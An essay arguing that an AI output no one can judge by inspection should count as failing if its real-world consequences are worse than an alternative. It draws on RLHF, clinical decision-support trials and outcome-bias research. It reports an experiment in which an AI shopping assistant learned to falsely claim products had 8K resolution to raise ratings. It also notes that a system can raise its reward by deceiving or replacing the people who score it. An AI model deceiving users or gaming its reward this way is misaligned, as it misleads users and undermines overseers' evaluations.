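# Eventual real-world consequences as the criterion for AI failure

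## What would it mean for an AI output to fail when nobody can judge it?

The outcome criterion is a proposed standard for deciding when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has failed. An output is anything the system produces that people or machines may act on, such as an answer, a plan, a design or an action. Most outputs can be checked by inspection. For example, a bilingual reader can check a translation, and a program either runs or crashes. The outcome criterion concerns unjudgeable outputs, whose quality no available human can determine by examining them, even with time and ordinary tools. It counts such an output as a failure if and only if the output leads to a worse world than some alternative would have.

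The question matters in practice because developers build AI systems by scoring outputs, and scoring them requires some view of what counts as good.

### How training scores an output

Much of this scoring takes place in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. At each step it measures the temperature and turns the heater on or off, earning a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Training favours whatever earned more reward, so over many rounds its policy, the rule that links each temperature to an action, improves and settles. In general, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually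 with later rewards discounted by a factor between 0 and 1.

Nobody has to judge the thermostat, because the room's temperature determines its reward. A language model that gives advice has no comparable measurement, so developers supply an evaluator, a person or system that scores the output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

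The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a reward for every response from many choices.

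Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a quantity that developers can measure early or easily and that stands in for the consequence they care about. In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt and one response and ends when the response is scored, so it excludes whatever happens when somebody acts on the response.

Scores no longer come only from human choices. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also lists language models that act as judges and signals from the trained model itself, such as its certainty or the agreement among its answers. The survey includes "outcome reward models" too, but "outcome" there means the finished response, not what the response goes on to cause. A standard test of such a model is whether it picks the response that people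 preferred.

### When the evaluator cannot tell

RLHF works only if human raters recognise good performance, as Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a mathematical account of what follows when they do not. A comparison can be hard because the two candidates are close in value. It can also be hard because the difference, though large, is hidden from anyone who reads with limited time and attention. In Xing's model the log odds of choosing one candidate over the other are

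η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that a person would find after taking in all the relevant evidence, β is the strength with which that difference reaches the actual choice, and η is a default pull from things like order, format or salience.

When η = 0, raters split 51 to 49 on two summaries of almost equal quality (Δ = 0.05) that they read with full attention (β = 1). They also split 51 to 49 on two plans when one is far better (Δ = 5) but they can barely detect the difference (β = 0.01). A Bradley–Terry reward model treats both pairs as near-ties. The number of labels needed to find out which candidate is better grows with 1/β², so a tenfold drop in β requires a hundred times as many labels. At β = 0, the labels contain no information about Δ, however many there are. Outputs that nobody can judge have β at or near zero. They are in one respect worse than Xing's hidden cases,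 because Xing assumes a verdict that careful deliberation would reach, and here no available human could reach it.

Evaluators who cannot tell whether an answer is good fall back on its surface features rather than scoring at random. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who scored language-model answers over three rounds tended to take dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. A system trained on such scores will learn to write densely and cite many sources.

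Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of drift in *RLHS*. They trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger language model playing the customers. Only the assistant could see each product's features. When customers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, their satisfaction rose steadily through training while their true utility, a score for how well the purchase met their needs, fell below zero. One assistant learned to claim that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. The customers were simulated, which limits what the result proves about people. The case was also easy in one way, because the missing fact was simple and anyone who unpacked the product would soon discover it.

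### Yudkowsky's argument about inspection

A better-informed or more patient evaluator would have caught the false claim about resolution. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that no amount of patience is enough for sufficiently capable systems. The essay lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most fields, will be lethal by default. Three of these reasons concern inspection.

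A system that is smarter than its operators searches options they would not think of, so they cannot foresee everything it might propose. Its proposals take effect in the real world, which is vast and which people only partly understand, so someone reading a proposal cannot tell whether the results will be good. If a plan achieves something people could not have achieved themselves, it relies on at least one fact they lacked, even if only that these actions produce this result. Without that fact, they cannot work out everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. The design relies on physical regularities nobody then knew, so the reader would not understand why cold air comes out, even though nobody is deceiving them.

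Yudkowsky seems right that inspection cannot provide certainty, but it would go too far to conclude that inspection is worthless. Nobody can trace all the effects of a new bridge or vaccine either, yet engineers and regulators can often tell good designs from bad ones. Critics add that in nearly every field of research, checking a result is far easier than producing it. But much of that checking consists of trying the thing out. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, contrasts fields that have experiments or formal proofs with conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where people must rely on "just thinking about it", and judges that the conceptual fields have a much weaker record of consensus and progress. Proofs can be checked by reading them, but an experiment is a small sample of consequences, and its success is no evidence that reading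 alone would have been enough. Yudkowsky's argument still supports the claim that some outputs cannot be judged by reading them, which is all the outcome criterion requires.

Suppose a city of 1,000,000 residents has 500 cases of waterborne illness a year. An AI system proposes changing the city's water treatment by reordering the filtering steps and varying the dose of disinfectant through the day. The engineers can read every instruction and confirm that the pumps can carry it out, but they can't work out whether more or fewer people will fall ill. They could try the new treatment in one district first, but then they would be judging it by its consequences.

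### Four standards of failure

Suppose the city adopts the plan. Whether the plan was a failure depends on the standard one applies, and four are in use.

RLHF relies on an evaluator's approval now, which for the water plan means judging how convincing the proposal looks. A more ambitious standard idealises the evaluator. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes research on "amplified oversight", which aims for feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. In one such method, debate, two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. Such oversight would address the human's limited attention, but not necessarily ignorance that the human and the system share. If the system is wrong about how the new doses react with the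 city's old pipes, a reviewer who understands its reasons perfectly may still approve the plan.

Engineers more often define failure by reference to a specification. According to Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), a computing service fails either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the intended function. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, similarly hold that an AI system fails when its decision runs contrary to the objectives behind its design. One of their cases is a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that stopped for a reversing delivery truck but did not sound its horn, and the truck clipped the shuttle's fender. They attribute the accident to a situation that the design did not provide for. The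 city's engineers face the same risk. They can specify legal limits for disinfectant, a budget and a minimum pressure, and the plan can meet all of these requirements and still make people ill in a way that nobody thought to list. Avižienis and Laprie's definition covers that case, because the specification was inadequate, but when nobody can judge the output, the illness will probably be what reveals the inadequacy.

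A process standard judges how an output was produced, regardless of its consequences. The water plan would pass if the system used good data, reasoned validly and concealed nothing. Process reward models, which score the steps of a model's reasoning, apply this kind of standard in training. Carlsmith also distinguishes process-focused from output-focused evaluation, but treats the process as evidence. Evaluators study how a system behaves on tasks that people can check and infer how it will behave on tasks they cannot. A strict process standard requires no such inference, because sound reasoning counts as success even if the residents fall ill.

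The remaining option is to judge an output by what happens after it is used. Liang and colleagues observe that in many settings an output's usefulness depends on the consequences of a person acting on it, rather than on the output itself. Policymakers already have a similar standard. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, for example to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is an AI hazard. An outbreak caused by the new treatment would be an incident, however careful the reasoning behind it. So would a handful of new illnesses from a treatment that prevented far more old ones, because the definition, unlike the outcome criterion,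 does not compare the illnesses caused with those prevented.

### The criterion as a formula

Let y be the output and b the baseline, the alternative with which one compares its result. Output y fails when

V_T(world with y) < V_T(world with baseline b).

V measures how good a world is, and T is the horizon, the length of time over which consequences count. For the water plan, V falls by one with each case of illness, b is the old treatment, and T is one year. If the old treatment would have resulted in 500 cases over that year, the plan fails if it results in more than 500.

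The criterion as stated does not specify any of the settings chosen in that example. Counting cases, for instance, gives an upset stomach the same weight as a death and leaves out cost, taste and effects on the river downstream. Liang and colleagues define utility as a discounted sum of rewards that reflect one user's preferences, which is reasonable for a shopper. But a criterion about the state of the world has to include people who never saw the output, and somebody has to decide how much each of them counts.

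Their shopping score also shows that whether advice counts as a failure depends on the baseline. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1, and one who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Advice that led a customer to pay twice the lowest price for a suitable product therefore scored 0.5, which is a success compared with no purchase but a failure compared with the best available option, which scores 1. Whatever the baseline, one of the two worlds in the formula is hypothetical. Once the city has adopted the plan, nobody can observe the year it would have had without it. Judging the plan therefore requires estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if a different output had been given or acted on.

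Liang and colleagues require only that the time horizon be long enough for the user to experience the results. For a television that could be one evening, but a change in water chemistry can act on pipes for decades.

There is also the matter of chance. The actual-outcome version of the criterion applies the formula to what really happened. The expected-outcome version compares probability-weighted averages of what could have happened, given some stated information I:

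E[V_T(world with y) | I] < E[V_T(world with baseline b) | I].

The expected-outcome version has to specify the information it uses because different people's beliefs give different averages. Liang and colleagues distinguish the value a user foresees at the end of a conversation from the value computed with the AI system's own model of the world, and they stress that the conversation can inflate the user's forecast. If the information consisted of the beliefs of an official whom the water proposal had just persuaded, the expected-outcome version would in effect judge the proposal by that official's approval.

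Finally, the formula includes no evaluator. Read literally, the plan fails if it makes more people ill, even if doctors blame the food and nobody ever connects the cases with the water. One could also require that somebody observe the result. That would make the criterion easier to use in training, because only a recorded result can change a reward, but records can mislead. Yudkowsky warns that a reward signal is not a reliable ground truth, because an output can also raise it by deceiving or replacing the people who generate it. If a treatment plan happened to change how clinics report stomach illness, recorded cases could fall to zero while residents stayed as sick as before.

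## Why let eventual consequences decide?

An evaluator who scores an output before anyone uses it can reward only what they can appreciate. The case for the outcome criterion starts from this weakness in its main rival. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) bases a programme for AI research on the same point. David Silver is known for the Go-playing system AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

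### The judge's ceiling

Silver and Sutton use the term "human prejudgement" for cases where experts score an AI's proposals without seeing what they lead to. They argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the AI cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

The city's engineers might give 8 out of 10 to a familiar water plan that would result in 450 cases of illness a year, and 4 to a plan that would result in 300 but varies the dose of disinfectant for no reason they can see. Training on these scores would push the system towards the familiar plan, and more training would only make it better at proposing what the engineers like. If the reward were instead minus the number of cases over the following year, the familiar plan would get −450 and the other −300, so training would favour the plan with fewer cases.

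Silver and Sutton call rewards of this second kind grounded, meaning that they come from the environment. The reward could be based on resting heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or measured carbon dioxide levels for a system meant to slow global warming. People can supply grounded rewards too, as long as they score an effect after it happens. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good is describing a consequence, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it.

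Silver and Sutton also argue from history. A system trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. The experts of each period would have approved. People got past these ideas by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton think that an AI system without similar contact with the world would become an echo chamber for what people already believe.

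Silver and Sutton's evidence that grounded rewards remove the ceiling on performance comes mostly from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But in both cases, results can be checked quickly, easily and exactly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this type never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. For open-ended problems, they propose a reward function that selects and combines measurements to suit each user's goal and changes when users are dissatisfied. They concede that this does not guarantee a perfect match with what people want. Steven Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved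 technical alignment problem*, strongly disputes that they have even the outline of a solution.

They also write that systems trained on human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge, which seems too strong. People often recognise a good idea that they could not have had themselves, so a system trained on their judgement can go beyond what they could produce. The argument here needs only the weaker claim that training cannot reliably find what the judge fails to appreciate, which includes unjudgeable outputs.

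All this concerns how to train a system, but it also bears on the outcome criterion, which is a claim about what counts as failure. Anyone who says that the engineers scored the two water plans wrongly must be judging the scores by some other standard, and the obvious one is how many people fall ill. A defender of idealised oversight might reply that the scores were wrong because better-informed engineers would have disagreed with them. But those engineers would prefer the unfamiliar plan because fewer people would fall ill under it, so their verdict also depends on the consequences. The argument applies only to outputs whose purpose is to bring something about. It doesn't cover a mathematical proof, for example, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on whether anybody uses it.

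A grounded reward can still be a poor proxy. Some medicines lower resting heart rate without improving fitness, and a tutor can raise exam results by drilling students on old papers.

### Advice does nothing until somebody acts on it

For advice there is a further reason to look at consequences: as Liang and colleagues observed, its usefulness depends on what people do with it. The expected value of a piece of advice y is therefore

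Σ P(a | y) × V(a),

where the sum runs over the actions a that the reader might take, P(a | y) is the probability of each action given the advice, and V(a) is the value of what follows. Say one treatment suggestion would prevent 10 relapses per 100 patients if clinicians always followed it, but they follow it a fifth of the time. It prevents 2. A weaker suggestion that would prevent 6, and that clinicians follow half the time, prevents 3. An expert who compared the two texts would prefer the one that does less good.

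Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, ran into this problem with AI Consult, a tool in which a language model reviews a clinician's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that the network's quality team audited the first version on 100 visits. On a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), the team gave 64 of the tool's responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess one. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

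Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background. The new version shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge. In the first month, clinicians who had it made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% more to 11.1% fewer. Managers then began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 12.7%. The underlying model was the same throughout, but Penda's engineers had also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

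Under the outcome criterion, a doctor whose patient ignores a correct warning has not failed, as long as the patient is no worse off than if the doctor had said nothing. The warning simply did no good. This is a reply to the objection that the criterion holds the adviser responsible for the listener. A more serious worry is that people may follow advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) found that health workers in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, followed about a third of a language model's recommendations. The workers were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plans closer to a physician's. This is evidence against relying on human readers to filter out bad advice, and another reason to measure what happens after the advice rather than the advice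 alone.

### What the physicians saw in Nairobi

If expert judgement reliably predicted consequences, it would matter less whether failure was defined by judgement or by consequences, at least where experts can judge. AI Consult offers the best test so far, because researchers measured both expert judgement and consequences in the same clinics.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. Most were clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and a year's internship. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

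A panel of 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. The two treatment figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

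Patients reported a much smaller difference. When Penda called them eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.234). Only about 39% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size.

### What happened to the patients

A second study made the patients' health its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The trial randomly assigned each clinical officer's patients as a group rather than individually. It enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without.

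Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know the patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures.

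| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool. The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher in the AI group, but the odds ratio differs because it accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. The mix of clinics was very different in the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, and another supplied 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison can be misleading. The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the trial is compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit, or a little harm.

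The same panel read the records of 2,000 visits without knowing who had used the tool, and its verdict was much clearer. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

### Better ratings without visibly healthier patients

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but few health interventions halve a bad outcome. If the tool really reduced failures by 23%, as the adjusted ratio suggests, a trial of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the reduction, by a rough calculation.

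The physicians' ratings implied a much smaller drop in failures than a halving. If the failure rate fell in proportion to the treatment errors that Korom and colleagues counted, it would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%, well within the trial's confidence interval. Under the trial's assumptions, detecting a change that small would take roughly 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave a similar figure, 139,000, in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The trial's result is therefore consistent with the physicians being right about the tool.

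Two weeks may also be too short to show a benefit. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and undiagnosed diabetes does most of its damage slowly. But Agweyu and colleagues checked some of the intermediate steps and found no clear improvement. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it, and 76% of their feverish patients received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the control group. Any long-term benefit would have to come about in some other way.

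Perhaps, then, many of the improvements did not matter to patients. In Korom and colleagues' study, the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits, while only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if an error lay behind every failure, most errors had no noticed effect within two weeks, partly because people often recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that where many conditions clear up by themselves, even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The raters also counted faults such as missing patient education, which can be real without affecting the patient's outcome within two weeks.

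The tool helped at least one patient. A clinical officer told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. An alert told her to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Helping one such child matters a great deal but hardly changes an average over thousands of patients. Much of the advice also had no chance to help because clinicians didn't fully follow it. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in another 573.

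The remaining possibility is that the raters valued the wrong things. In both Kenyan studies they judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of Korom and colleagues' study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A fuller note makes the same care look more thorough. Pairs of physicians also agreed only weakly on whether a visit contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Korom and colleagues gave the same rating task to GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 12.7% fewer in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that this may be because a language model was already checking the notes as the clinicians wrote them, so the notes came to match what a language model would rate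 as good care.

Abaluck and colleagues tested this possibility more directly. In the Nigerian clinics they studied, health workers wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and rated both versions without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians who had only the written notes and test results also rated both versions. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these patients found a drop of under 4 points, which could be due to chance. Laboratory tests also showed little benefit from the tool. The revised plans included fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and they caught no more of the patients who had these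 conditions.

That seems to count against judging from written records, but it does not settle who was right. Abaluck and colleagues had picked the 59 patients because the examining physicians' ratings of them were extreme or had changed sharply. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic reviewers expected more benefit from extra treatment. The reviewers may have known more about long-term risk, or the examining physicians may have known which patients would keep taking the pills. Nobody can check, because the examining physician treated everyone, for ethical reasons, and no patient received the care in either version of the plan.

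Measures of consequences also have faults. Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial partly depended on expert opinion, since the panel decided what counted as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Patients' behaviour can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted a drug and were satisfied when they got it. The result also depends on which consequences are counted. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, which cost 4 cents per patient to run, so on money alone the tool did slightly better than the old practice.

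The small size of the trial is the best-supported of these explanations, and it is enough to explain the result even if the experts were right. The Nigerian evidence still gives some reason to suspect that ratings based on records exaggerate the benefit. The tool is meant to improve health, and the ratings do not measure how much healthier anyone became.

Experts could judge all of these outputs. A family physician, for example, can read an alert about an infant's heart rate and say whether it makes sense. The trial shows how approval and measured consequences can lead to different conclusions about one tool, but not how often they would do so for outputs that no expert can understand. Nobody could meaningfully rate such outputs, so a clinic would have only the follow-up calls. If those calls showed that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, the clinic could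 not tell whether the tool was slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

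## Can an output fail without doing harm, or do harm without failing?

In the Kenyan trial, chance made it hard to tell whether the tool had helped. Chance is also a problem for the outcome criterion itself, because it can make good advice turn out badly or bad advice turn out well. The criterion's "if and only if" means that a bad result is both sufficient and necessary for an output to be a failure, and there are counterexamples to both claims.

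### A good plan with a bad result

Suppose the new water treatment has a 90% chance of preventing 50 of the city's 500 yearly cases of illness and a 10% chance of causing 200 extra ones. The expected number of cases prevented is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25.

The plan passes on the expected-outcome version if those probabilities are the stated information and the old treatment is the baseline. If the city is unlucky and 700 people fall ill, the plan fails on the actual-outcome version, even though a council that knew the odds and cared only about the number of cases would have been right to adopt it.

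The two versions rarely differ over a long series of outputs. If 100 cities adopted plans with these odds and their outcomes were independent, the plans would prevent 2,500 cases on average, and the chance that they caused more cases than they prevented would be under one in a thousand. The versions differ over single outputs and over series whose outcomes are linked. For example, if all 100 cities had the same old pipes, the plans might all work or all go wrong.

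Moral philosophers have long argued about the same problem in human conduct. Consequentialism, in its best-known form, is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Most of its defenders offer it as a standard of rightness, not as a method for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets out several views about which consequences count and tests them on the case of Alice, who meets a runaway teenager asking for money to get home. She reasonably believes that a bus ticket will help, so she buys one and puts the teenager on the bus, but the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. If only actual consequences count, Alice acted wrongly, and opponents find this absurd enough to refute the theory. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion but call her act blameless wrongdoing, because her motives were good and she could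 not have foreseen the accident.

A defender of the actual-outcome version can say the same about the water plan. The reply seems easier to accept there, because calling a plan a failure need not accuse anybody. An engineer who writes "failed" next to the plan may mean only that 200 more people fell ill. The reply is harder to accept when people act on the label. If the city abandons the method after one unlucky year, or a developer lowers a reward because of that year, they are treating bad luck as a defect in the plan.

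Other consequentialists avoid the verdict on Alice by counting different consequences: those that the agent foresaw, could have foreseen or intended, or those that were objectively likely. The encyclopedia separates these views with a family and some rotten meat. Bob feeds it to his children without noticing the rot, though he would have noticed if he had been paying attention. His wife Carol sees the rot and serves the meat anyway, hoping that nobody will get sick. Their son Don, who doesn't know that rotten meat is dangerous, feeds it to his little sister. In each case the meat makes somebody ill. Whether the act was wrong depends on the view:

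| | Actual | Foreseen | Foreseeable | Intended | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Bob | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Carol | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Don | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |

The expected-outcome version requires a similar choice, because the probabilities have to be based on someone's information. Several of the options work badly for unjudgeable outputs. If harm counts only when people could have foreseen it, hardly any unjudgeable output will fail, because people cannot tell what such an output will do by examining it. If harm counts only when the AI system foresaw it, a system that never considered the city's old pipes is in Bob's position, and its carelessness excuses it. If only intended harm counts, a system that expected an outbreak but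 did not aim to cause one would not have failed.

One could ask instead what the system would have predicted with reasonable care, but someone would then have to decide how much care is reasonable for a system that has more knowledge than its judges. Objective likelihood probably fits the outcome criterion best, because it concerns the world rather than anyone's state of mind. But some philosophers deny that probabilities can be fully objective. And when nobody understands an output, the main evidence of how likely it is to turn out badly is how often similar outputs have done so, which means that even someone who defines failure by expected consequences will end up counting actual ones.

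Other people's choices can also make a sound output harmful. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman is given steak knives whose pattern happens to remind her of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. She would not have killed him if the present had been spoons. Most people would say that she, not the giver, caused the death, because her voluntary act came between the gift and the death. If a shopping assistant had recommended the knives, the recommendation would be a failure under the actual-outcome version.

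The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible remedy, "proximate consequentialism", which ignores whatever follows from a later voluntary act or coincidence. This would clear the assistant, but it would also exclude almost all harm from advice, because advice has its effects through the voluntary acts of the people who take it. Even a purchase based on a false claim about a television's resolution might not count, though one could argue that an act based on false information is not fully voluntary. The expected-outcome version doesn't need this remedy, because knives are very unlikely to lead to a killing and very likely to be useful in a kitchen.

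### How people judge a decision once they know the result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments on whether a decision's result affects how people judge it. In the first, 20 students read about 15 medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided that a 55-year-old man with a heart condition should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs, decisions with good results scored 0.70 points higher (t(19) = 4.04, p < 0.001). Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should have counted. Seven said no, but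 their ratings showed the same bias.

A student might suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out. To rule this out, the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his decision to gamble on a scale from −30 to 30, and the average was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result made a difference even when he turned the gamble down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

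In the fifth experiment, more people gained trust in a student who chose badly and won than in one who chose well and lost. Participants imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with each getting $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix was unknown. In one version, the student drew a red card from the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. Switching was a mistake, because the red card was evidence that the mystery deck had plenty of red cards. In another version, the student drew a black card from the mystery deck, sensibly switched, and lost again. Of the 29 people who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that student decide for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

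In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. When the doctor had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a successful operation and 0.45 after a failed one, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.26). When the patient had decided for himself, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations (0.62 to 0.93). The effect also appeared among the 44 participants who said that results should not count (0.64 standard deviations, 0.21 to 1.08).

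The design may explain some of this. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly state whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn their attention to the result. Neither study included a group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

The experiments show that people's opinion of a decision depends on its result even when they have all the information the decision-maker had, but they don't show that this is a mistake. Baron and Hershey call the effect a bias because they assume that information arriving after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. Most participants in the replication rejected that premise. When Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account, the average answers in the four groups were between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale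 from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Perhaps these participants were confused, or were defending the ratings they had just given. The premise seems right at least about the quality of thinking, since nobody can predict a roulette wheel by thinking better.

Under the outcome criterion, the unlucky water plan failed even if its reasoning was excellent, because the quality of reasoning is a matter for a process standard. The danger is that people will infer from the failure that the reasoning was bad. In another of their experiments, Baron and Hershey asked students to predict a doctor's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Students who said that results should be irrelevant to the prediction still gave scores 3.4 points lower, on average, after a bad result. Someone who records that a water plan failed will probably also think less of the system that produced it, sometimes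 without good reason.

Sometimes the reason is good, though. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that with nothing else to go on, it is reasonable to suspect that a bad result came from a bad decision. Suppose the council thinks the water plan is equally likely to be the one described above, which goes wrong 10% of the time, or a worse one that goes wrong 60% of the time. After one bad year, the probability that it is the worse plan rises from 50% to

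0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

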